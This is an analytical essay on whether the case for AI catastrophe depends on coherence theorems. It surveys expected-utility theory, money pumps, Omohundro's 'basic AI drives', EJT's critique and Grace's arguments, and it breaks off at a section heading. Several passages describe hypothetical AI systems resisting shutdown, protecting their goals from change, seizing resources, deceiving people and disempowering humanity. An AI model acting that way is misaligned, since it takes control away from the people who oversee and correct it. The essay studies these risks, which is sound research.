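# Does the case for AI catastrophe survive without coherence theorems?

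## What coherence theorems are and why they entered the argument about AI

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, some proved and some only supposed, that connect consistency in an agent's choices with avoiding pointless loss. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. The *Coherence theorems* entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety and mathematics, gives their general form as a requirement that an agent's beliefs or behaviour be viewable as consistent in some way, "or else penalty Y happens".

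In arguments about AI, "coherence theorem" usually has a narrower meaning: a supposed theorem that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. From 2007 onwards, some researchers used this claim to predict how advanced AI would behave, and argued from the prediction that AI could be extremely dangerous. The danger at issue here is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, caused by AI. Critics now reply that no such theorem exists.

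### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, with a probability of 100%. Roughly, an agent prefers one lottery to another if it would take the first when offered a choice between them.

An outcome's utility is a number representing how much an agent wants it. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. An agent is an expected utility maximiser if an observer can describe its choices as always picking the option with the highest expected utility.

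For example, an agent might value fruit at the exchange rates in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), with a utility of 2 for an orange, 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a plum. The agent has an apple, and someone offers to trade it for a fair coin toss that gives the agent an orange on heads or a plum on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The apple has a utility of 1, so the agent accepts, even though tails would leave it worse off.

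Where do the numbers come from? An agent need not carry a table of utilities around with it. A representation theorem gives conditions on preferences under which suitable numbers are bound to exist. The best-known one dates from the 1940s and is the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent is representable as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

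- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This excludes preferential gaps, where the agent has no preference between two options and still has none after a slight improvement to one of them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to the same gamble with Y in the place of X. What might have happened instead makes no difference to the ranking.
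- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the chance of X is high enough, and loses to Y when the chance of Z is high enough. So no outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every risk of it, however tiny.

The fruit example shows how the axioms produce utilities. We can set the utility of getting nothing at 0 and of an orange at 2. Given the other axioms, continuity ensures that there is some chance of an orange that the agent ranks equal to a certain apple. If that chance is 50%, the apple's utility is half the orange's, or 1. If the matching chance for a plum is 25%, the plum's utility is 0.5. By independence, replacing the plum in the coin toss with a 25% chance of an orange doesn't change how the agent ranks the toss. The toss is therefore equivalent to a 62.5% chance of an orange (50% plus half of 25%), while the apple is equivalent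 to only a 50% chance. The agent takes the toss, and the sum of weighted utilities only records preferences it already had.

This is why writers on the subject often say "as if". Doubling every utility would not change the agent's choices. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a hospital administrator who would never put a price on a life. If the administrator spends his budget to save as many lives as possible, an outsider can still approximately describe his decisions as buying lives at one consistent price.

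### Money pumps

The theorem applies to agents that satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show that agents should satisfy them. The usual argument that they should is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a simple example. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a small fee, say a cent, to swap it for a quince. It will pay another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple, which leaves it with the fruit it started with and three cents less. Repeating the cycle a hundred times would cost it three dollars. Keeping the apple would have left it with the same fruit and more money, so the trades were a dominated strategy.

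These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. No set of utilities could represent them, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

Yudkowsky builds a money pump for independence from a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss beforehand ends the game half the time, so the two preferences together violate independence. Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to the $1 million option and a coin toss that decides whether the game takes place. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the game goes ahead,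 the player now faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player loses two pennies if the game goes ahead and one if it doesn't, and would have done better in either case to leave the switch alone.

Arguments about AI often conflate money pumps with representation theorems. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes no reference to exploitation or dominated strategies. A money-pump argument does, but it relies on assumptions about how the agent plans and what it does from one trade to the next, and those assumptions might be false.

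### From consistent choices to dangerous machines

The coherence argument is that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies and so will be representable as maximising expected utility. EJT notes that authors typically go on from there to predict dangerous behaviour. The full inference has four steps:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
2. So they will be representable as expected utility maximisers.
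3. So they will be goal-directed: they will tend to choose actions because of the outcomes they expect those actions to bring about, across varied situations.
4. So they will seek power and resources, and will resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

The case for AI catastrophe derives power-seeking from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and a system whose goal is to make money would both benefit from more computers, and neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off. A wish to survive therefore follows from almost any goal, so nobody has to build it in.

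The argument that an agent which avoids dominated strategies can be represented as maximizing expected utility has two steps, and only the second is a mathematical theorem. The first step, that such an agent will satisfy the four axioms, rests on money-pump arguments. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the second, that preferences satisfying those axioms have an expected utility representation.

The rest of the argument is about machines. It predicts that training, competition or self-modification will lead advanced systems to avoid dominated strategies. According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss would change a system from within only if the system could detect the inconsistency in its preferences, the realistic chance of loss were large enough to be worth attention, the prospect of loss motivated the system to become consistent, and it could alter its own preferences. Any of these conditions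 could fail in a capable system. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

The axioms place no limit on what an agent may care about, so they don't imply that an agent who can be represented as maximizing utility will also be goal-directed. That depends on which utility functions real systems will have. Whether a goal-directed system seeks power depends on its situation as well as its goals. More resources must be useful for what it wants, and it must be able to get them.

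### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought the argument into the discussion of AI. EJT suggests that his *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) is the original source of the claim about exploitation.

Omohundro explained his approach that September at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. In the talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he conceded that nobody could assume that an AI which had evolved in some complicated way would obey a list of axioms. He thought it was a stronger argument to show that breaking the axioms would leave a system worse off. So he recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. His example was a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley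 to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles. He claimed as a theorem that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro also expected machines to lose their vulnerabilities through self-improvement. Evolution removes only the irrationalities that cause trouble. He recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this behavior only if birds had evolved among shiny bumpers. An AI able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that no rival had yet exploited. He therefore expected systems of every design, whether neural networks or theorem provers, to end up with the same rational structure.

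From that structure he derived four "drives": towards efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described such drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In a talk based on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, spelled out how harm could come from so harmless a purpose:

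- a robot that someone has turned off plays no more chess, so it will try to prevent that;
- a change to its utility function would lead it to pursue something other than chess, so it will protect the function it has;
- more space, energy and matter would help it meet its goal, and it has no built-in concern for whoever gets hurt when it takes them.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a system that rewrites its own goals to make a threat of retaliation credible, but he treated them as odd cases. Even if his mathematics had been sound, it would have shown only that a system would be a rational agent with some utility function or other. The chess robot is alarming because its utility function concerns events in the world and has no term for human interests, and Omohundro assumed both features rather than deriving them. An early critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI prediction case study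 5*, objected instead to a key assumption, that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function at all.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its most widely read form. In a lecture at Stanford in May 2016, *The AI Alignment Problem*, he discussed what goals people should give to very capable machines. The outline in *AI Alignment*, MIRI's abridged transcript, starts with a section headed "Coherent decisions imply a utility function" and then moves to agents with suspend buttons and the stability of goals under self-modification. The four-step inference follows the same order, from consistent choice to the problem of resistance to correction.

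*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital the next year, concentrates on the first half. Omohundro had predicted what self-improving machines would turn themselves into, whereas Yudkowsky asked how a very capable machine would look to the people watching it. He granted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that a powerful machine might waste resources in ways too subtle for humans to notice, in which case they would do well to think of it as coherent anyway. He concluded that, "by default and barring special cases", expected utility was the one obvious candidate for describing such a machine, at least approximately.

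This claim is more careful than Omohundro's. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. For the real argument, he referred readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. The essay also does not argue that AI is dangerous; for that argument, its reading list directs readers to instrumental convergence.

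### Four routes to catastrophe

Four lines of argument, or routes, lead from facts about advanced AI to catastrophe. The first is the coherence argument, extended through goal-directedness to power-seeking. The second is the argument from competence. If AI systems become far better than people at getting what they aim for, and their aims conflict with human ones, people will lose, whether or not the systems satisfy any axioms. The third is the argument from selection, which says that competition among AI systems will favour those that gain resources and influence, whatever their designers intended. The fourth concerns deliberate training. Developers want systems that pursue goals over long and varied tasks, and may produce dangerous agents while making useful ones.

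An argument is conjunctive when every step in it is needed. Each of the four routes is conjunctive, and such arguments weaken quickly as they get longer. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. A case is disjunctive when any one of several routes would be enough to establish it. People who fear catastrophe often present their case as disjunctive, and on that view, refuting the coherence argument still leaves three other routes to the same conclusion.

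That holds only to the extent that the arguments for catastrophe are independent. The coherence argument was supposed to explain why advanced AI would have goals at all and why it would pursue them so relentlessly. The other arguments may depend on the same two claims, in which case they would all fail if either claim were false.

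## How much of the coherence argument has been lost

Critics make two different objections to the coherence argument, which readers often conflate. EJT denies that any theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. In Katja Grace's reconstruction (*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, 2021), Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion would be empty even if such a theorem existed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

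These objections can both be right, even though EJT describes agents that no utility function can represent and Shah holds that every agent has some utility function that fits it. Whether a utility function fits an agent depends on what counts as one of the agent's options.

### What the cited theorems prove

EJT went through the results that writers on AI had called coherence theorems and checked each against the claim that the argument needs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing in it about loss, and several of the others fall short in their own ways:

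- Leonard Savage's theorem is also a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the agent's probabilities as given, whereas Savage constructed them from its preferences. He too started from axioms, and dominated strategies play no part in the result.
- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed loss, but only the kind that comes from inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has then spent $1.20 to collect $1. The remedy is to fix the probabilities, and that places no constraint on what the agent prefers.
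- Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief satisfying certain axioms behave like probabilities. It concerns neither preferences nor loss.

The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky offered as the real argument behind his essay, comes closest, because it does connect dominated strategies with expected utility. If the world can be in one of two states, rain or sun, we can plot each of an agent's possible policies as a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in sun on the other. A policy that no other available policy dominates lies on the outer edge of these points. Provided the agent can randomise between policies, we can draw a straight line through that policy's point with every other policy on or below it. The slope of the line gives relative weights for rain and sun. If we treat those weights as probabilities, the policy maximises expected utility.

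But to plot the points we need a single number for how good each outcome is, and we can get one only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. EJT made this point to a commenter who asked how an agent with incomplete preferences could escape the theorem. Without completeness there is no real-valued utility function, so we can't plot the points, draw the line or read off the probabilities. The theorem therefore assumes much of what the coherence argument was meant to establish.

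Omohundro's own derivation has a similar hole. A circular series of trades shows at most that an agent's preferences should not be circular, but transitivity requires more than that. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences. EJT argues that Omohundro missed this difference because he ignored completeness. For choices under uncertainty, Omohundro relied on a simplified version of a 1987 argument by the economist Green. Green had assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed only to have given independence "a qualified bolstering".

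### The money pump for completeness

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this even if it has to take one of the options, because it may have a preferential gap instead. EJT's test for telling a gap from indifference is to improve one option slightly. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot will make the agent prefer it. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. That agent has a preferential gap and isn't indifferent, even if it picks between the egg and the album at random.

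So the argument needs some reason to think that advanced AI will have no gaps. The obvious candidate is a money pump, which EJT credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has gaps between A and B and between A-minus and B. It starts with A and knows that two offers are coming:

1. It can swap A for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
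2. If it accepted, it can swap B for A-minus. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.

An agent that makes both swaps has lost a dollar for nothing. But it could have refused either swap without giving up anything it preferred, so EJT calls this a non-forcing money pump.

The agent can avoid even the chance of a loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. When it swaps A for B, it turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent now refuses it and keeps the album. By its own standards, the agent loses nothing by refusing, because it had no preference for A-minus over B.

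EJT proves that the policy would never make the agent act against its preferences in any other series of trades if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. The policy would make it act against its preferences only if the policy ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, the agent would prefer A to both B and C, and since it could foresee the later choice, it would have taken A at the start. The same reasoning extends to longer series of trades.

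### Gustafsson's stronger pump

In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to rule out this escape. According to EJT, his argument begins with decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each one leads.

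Once the agent holds the album (B), it can no longer get back the original egg (A). If separability is true, having once had the egg cannot make it irrational to accept A-minus now. Yet making both swaps is irrational, because the agent ends up with A-minus when it could have had A. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Since the second swap was not irrational, the first must have been. He concludes that a rational agent will keep A rather than move on to a choice between A-minus and B. He uses this rule of precaution to construct a new money pump, which forces an agent with a preferential gap to take a loss.

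EJT replies that Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what machines will do. The prediction holds only if advanced systems choose without regard to options they can no longer reach. Any system that records what it has turned down and acts on that record is a counterexample. Such a system is easy to imagine, and it has a good reason to use the record, because this protects it from loss.

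One can also doubt the rule of precaution itself. A commenter on EJT's essay imagined someone with no preference between apples and bananas, who can have a banana now or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The rule requires this person to take the banana now, however unlikely they are to choose the worse banana later. This would make sense if apples and bananas were exactly equal in value, because then even a tiny risk of ending up with the worse banana would be a reason to prefer taking the banana now. But with a preferential gap, the two are not exactly equal, so such a small risk need not settle the choice.

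If completeness fails, the arguments for other axioms are undermined too. EJT notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. EJT suspects that earlier, less careful versions of those arguments do too, but this is only a suspicion, and the literature contains many such arguments.

Nobody has a money pump for continuity, even assuming completeness, as the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. The closest case involves an agent that will accept no risk, however small, of some terrible outcome. Such an agent would pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten chance of the outcome, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has suffered no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look odd. Bales imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing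 that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It might behave this way, and it isn't obvious that its designers would want to change it.

### Replies to the missing-theorem objection

EJT's essay drew many replies. Some readers objected mainly to its title, *There are no coherence theorems*. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions sometimes fail. On this view, a coherence theorem is any result that derives an interesting property from plausible principles of choice, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously qualifies. EJT is happy for people to use the term that way. But the coherence argument depends on a theorem about dominated strategies, and changing the definition doesn't provide one.

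The same reader thought EJT was attacking a position that hardly anyone held, that every advanced AI must maximise expected utility exactly. The reader argued that a very powerful system might violate the axioms in one tiny case that never comes up and be just as dangerous. EJT answered that the target was the weaker claim that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An agent with gaps that follows the policy is a counterexample even to this, because nobody could exploit its gaps, even with full control over which trades to offer.

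Another commenter tried to supply the missing theorem. The commenter argued that charging an agent a penny for each step round a circle of preferences establishes transitivity. If the agent has a preferential gap between two goods, it has no preference that would lead it to object to a swap, so the goods can be swapped in whichever direction helps to complete a circle. The complete class theorem would then apply. This argument fails because the penny trades rule out only circles, and an agent that remembers what it turned down will refuse the swap that completes one.

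A different line of reply is that completeness is a reasonable thing to expect, with or without a money pump. An AI that can reflect on its values and has cheap computation available would surely work out whether it wants the egg or the album more, at least when much depends on the answer. This has some force. Reflection probably would close many gaps. But it would have to close all of them, and the argument gives no reason to think it would. Humans reflect a good deal and still have gaps. Commenters also described ways in which a capable system could end up with incomplete preferences:

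- working out a preference between every pair of options might take too much computation;
- a system that learned its values from people might learn their gaps as well;
- developers might train a system to take a default action whenever its situation is unfamiliar, whatever trade is on offer.

A preferential gap does not make an agent foolish. Someone with no preference between an apple and a banana will still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

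Perhaps the most interesting reply is that decision theory concerns outward behaviour, so what goes on inside the agent doesn't matter. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, it refuses to swap the album for a slightly worse egg. To an observer, this looks just like a preference for the album. If the agent runs for long enough, it will have settled so many choices that it appears to have complete preferences.

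EJT concedes part of this. After a wide enough variety of past choices, the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though that could take a very long time and might never happen. Choosing A over B commits the agent to refusing anything worse than B, but it can still choose either A or an improved B. EJT also argues that the coherence argument cannot rely on outward behaviour alone. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop. If it enjoys that particular sequence of trades, it is getting what it paid for. To predict whether the agent will change, we must first say what it has preferences about. Once we have said that flavours (or eggs and albums) are what matter, an observer can see from the agent's choices that its preferences have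 gaps.

The policy also requires an agent to store what it turned down, and one commenter asked whether the agent could make better use of that memory. The same commenter doubted that the policy would help an agent surrounded by hostile ones, since a sheep cannot decline a wolf's offer to eat it. These are fair points about which designs will do well in practice, but they don't restore the theorem. Completeness is demanding too, because the agent must work out an exchange rate between everything and everything else.

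EJT amended the policy in response to one objection. Suppose an agent turns down a safe option for a better gamble and has bad luck. Someone then offers it a slightly worse version of the safe option, which is still better than what it has. Under the original policy, it must refuse, which is absurd. Under the amended policy, the agent rules out options worse than those it turned down only if it has learned nothing relevant since.

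A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the agent knows which trades are coming, since real systems often don't. EJT points out that complete preferences offer no protection here. An agent may pass up A because it expects something better, and then be offered only worse things. That loss comes from its beliefs rather than its preferences. But EJT has also become less sure that foresight is a fair assumption when predicting AI, and allows that without it there may be a good money pump for transitivity after all. The case against completeness is therefore firmer than the case against the other axioms.

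### What an agent with gaps would look like

One commenter suggested that we can think of an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences as rolling a die before a series of trades to pick one utility function from a set, then acting on that function throughout. The agent prefers X to Y when every function in the set ranks X higher, and has a preferential gap between them when the functions disagree. EJT replied that this conjecture roughly matches a theorem already in the literature on incomplete preferences.

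An agent like this resembles a committee that acts on a preference only when its members are unanimous. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier proposed a similar agent, which makes a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get. EJT observes that this rule keeps the agent from ending up with A-minus but can also make it miss improvements. If the agent can swap A for B and then B for an improved A, it refuses the first trade. An agent that remembers what it turned down can take both trades.

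EJT has since proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI that allows people to shut it down. But an agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser can still want the resources that Omohundro worried about. If more computing power would help the agent do better by each of its utility functions, then the functions all rank more computing power above less, and the agent prefers to have more.

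### The twitching robot

Shah disputes the conclusion drawn from the theorem, not the theorem itself. Even a robot that twitches on the floor all day and achieves nothing is an expected utility maximiser under some utility function. One such function gives 1 if the robot does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far, and 0 if it does anything else. Each twitch earns the maximum, so the robot maximises this function.

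The same trick works for any behaviour, because the axioms don't restrict what an agent may want. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, ending up where they started with less money. Nobody calls this a money pump, because the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris. The robot might have equally specific preferences about how history unfolds. So if we know only that an AI will maximise expected utility, we cannot infer that it will gather resources, resist shutdown or do anything else in particular.

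This also explains how Shah and EJT can both be right. If an agent's options are whole histories of the world, including its own actions, then a utility function can represent any agent, and the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility is true but rules out no behaviour. If its options are things like eggs, albums and money, the claim does rule out some behaviour, but the theorems don't show that it is true. The coherence argument needs a set of options for which the claim both rules out some behaviour and has to be true, and its defenders have not identified one.

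Perhaps we can set aside the robot's bizarre utility function because no training process would produce it. Developers grade AI systems on results, and a system that spends its time going round in circles will score poorly. That is a sensible reason to expect systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how people train machines and would be just as good if nobody had ever proved a theorem about expected utility. Shah argued that mathematics alone cannot show that advanced AI will have goals, not that it will lack them.

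### Pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks that people have drawn too strong a lesson from the robot. She accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it could still make some kinds much more likely than others. She also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent does, but an agent whose actual preferences conflict still has a reason to change.

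Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, and the user cannot attend the classes that justified the upgrade. An observer could suppose that the program prefers this exact sequence of purchases. But if the program has one preference for better memberships and another for saving money, and weighs them differently each time it compares two deals, then it is giving money away by its own standards.

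Grace thinks the waste might lead the program to correct itself, lead its makers to correct it, or make it lose out to more consistent competitors. She guesses that a corrected system will usually resemble the original with less internal conflict, and will therefore pursue its aims more effectively. For example, a company that changes its chief executive every week, with each new one reversing the last one's plans, would get more done under any one of them. Correction is unlikely to turn a system that cares about money or clicks into one that cares about a precise sequence of twitches. If that is right, pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directedness.

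Grace offers this as a guess about tendencies, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent, and most people still choose inconsistently in Allais's gambles. She adds that machines may be easier to reform than people. But a system with nothing like preferences may be under no pressure at all. Her argument explains how a system with weak and conflicting goals could come to pursue them strongly, but not why it would have goals to begin with.

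Grace's argument also depends on an unclear idea of actual preferences. She needs them to be more than a summary of behaviour, since otherwise Shah can always supply a utility function that makes the behaviour coherent. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, a couple cannot agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving the same way, but only the second contains a conflict that may soon set it moving. The comparison is persuasive because we already know what it is for a person to want something, but we have no such understanding of preferences inside a neural network. In a footnote, Grace tries to define a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is mostly a description of behaviour again. Without a better account, it is hard to say which systems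 her argument covers or how strongly the pressure acts on them.

EJT's policy also limits how far the pressure would go. Grace imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it trades when the exchange rate is between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, and expects it to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve. If it sells a red ball for ten blue balls and then buys one back for fifteen, it loses five blue balls. But it can avoid this without a fixed rate, by remembering that it once turned down keeping the red ball and refusing any trade that would leave it with a red ball and fewer blue ones than before. The threat of loss gives it a reason to stop wasting balls, but not to become an expected utility maximiser.

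Bales questions whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Bales considers it false that AI would do so, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that maximised it. The argument that AI would avoid exploitation is that developers will put enormous effort into making it competent, and that being open to exploitation makes an agent less competent. But if an inconsistency will probably lose a system three cents over its lifetime, and removing it would take a dollar's worth of computing, the competent choice is to leave it alone. A commenter on EJT's essay described the same trade-off in his own work. When he asks people to score how much they value various things, their answers are inconsistent, and getting consistent ones takes so much effort that he now rarely tries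 except for large projects.

The pressure towards coherence will therefore differ between systems. An AI that trades in financial markets all day could lose far more from circular preferences than one that summarises documents.

### Three different losses

People who say that the coherence argument has failed may mean that it no longer has a theorem behind it, that its conclusion is not inevitable, or that there is no reason to expect pressure towards coherence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

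EJT refuted the theorem with one kind of counterexample, which was enough because the theorem was a claim about every agent. The agent in the egg and album example violates completeness but can avoid the losses that were supposed to follow. The replies under the essay make good points about terminology, memory and foresight, but none of them proves the theorem. Someone might still prove a weaker result, for example about agents that are only approximately coherent or that face hostile opponents, but it would need assumptions about the agent's environment that the original argument didn't make.

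The claim of inevitability is lost too, for several separate reasons. An agent might avoid exploitation while keeping its preferential gaps. It might refuse every risk of some terrible outcome, in violation of continuity, and suffer no guaranteed loss. It might tolerate a little exploitation because changing its preferences would take too many resources. Or it might satisfy every axiom while doing nothing but twitch. Defenders of completeness would have to rule out the first possibility, and the others would still remain. This loss matters more to the case for catastrophe, because the coherence argument was supposed to apply to any sufficiently advanced system, however people had built it, and that depended on inevitability.

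Nobody has shown that there is no pressure towards coherence. EJT claims only that money pumps give us little reason to think AI systems will maximise expected utility, and leaves room for other reasons. Shah's robot shows that a coherent system can be harmless, but doesn't show that this is likely. It would be surprising if a system that cared about money, and could see itself wasting it, had no tendency to stop. Still, the case for this pressure rests on Grace's examples and common sense, with no estimate of how strong the pressure is. Researchers can measure whether AI models become more coherent as they become more capable. In the meantime, pressure towards coherence can strengthen a case for danger only where there is already another reason to think a system will have goals.

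## Danger from superior competence and conflicting goals

The argument from competence starts from goals instead of axioms about preference:

1. Some advanced AI systems will pursue goals.
2. They will be better than humans at getting what they pursue.
3. Some of their goals will conflict with human interests.
4. So where the two conflict, humans will lose.

The argument from superior competence and conflicting goals doesn't refer to a utility function. Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart give a careful version in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). They call a system goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. In a note, they say they mean this to be a weaker condition than having a consistent utility function. Humans meet it, even though many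 choose inconsistently in Allais's gambles.

AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI would lead to a future about as bad as human extinction if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. This standard differs slightly from extinction or permanent disempowerment because it concerns how bad the future is rather than who controls it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by AI Impacts, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is paperclips, while humanity's is to flourish. The future is some compromise between the two goals, but if the system is far more competent than people, the compromise may be nearly all paperclips. Yudkowsky similarly described the danger in 2024 as coming "from competent AI, AI that predicts correctly and steers successfully".

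The coherence argument is only one of three reasons in AI Impacts' version to expect goal-directed systems. The others are that such systems would be economically valuable and that training may produce them by accident. Anyone who drops the coherence argument can still accept the first premise for the other two reasons.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is easy to accept in the weak sense that AI Impacts gives it. The second is harder to assess, because a system can be smarter than a person without being more powerful than people working together. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge and institutions that other people built up. Similarly,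 the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. We should therefore not expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

Grace has other doubts about this premise:

- The AI's rivals will be humans with AI tools of their own, so its lead may be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests.
- Some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can win at noughts and crosses more often than the best humans.
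- Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and trust. If an AI's earnings go to its owners, the AI may gain little from its work.

These points count more against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and that they would eventually do most of the world's thinking if people kept building hardware. AI Impacts allows for both a single system that quickly destroys humanity and many systems that slowly accumulate resources. The second possibility remains plausible despite most of Grace's doubts.

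The third premise is about conflict, but different goals need not conflict. In one of Grace's examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be cubes, so red cubes would satisfy both. They conflict only if both projects need something scarce, such as energy. The argument therefore relies on instrumental convergence, which leads agents with different goals to compete for the same means.

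The size of the difference between an AI's goals and ours matters too. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals are not quite what we would want, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity. Grace adds that humans already differ in their values, so an AI whose values fall within the human range might be no worse than having other people in charge. She compares learning values with learning faces. An image generator trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

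Thorstad makes a related point about an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. When Thorstad suggested this to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a capable system would understand what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what the system would do. A system with hostile goals would have reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad acknowledges that such systems may have incentives to deceive.

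Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do things no individual could, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One might reply that corporations consist of humans, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace answers that the original argument should then include whichever of these facts makes the difference. If the relevant fact is that corporations lack coherence, then the argument depends on AI systems being coherent, which it was meant to avoid.

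### Tending towards a goal without maximising it
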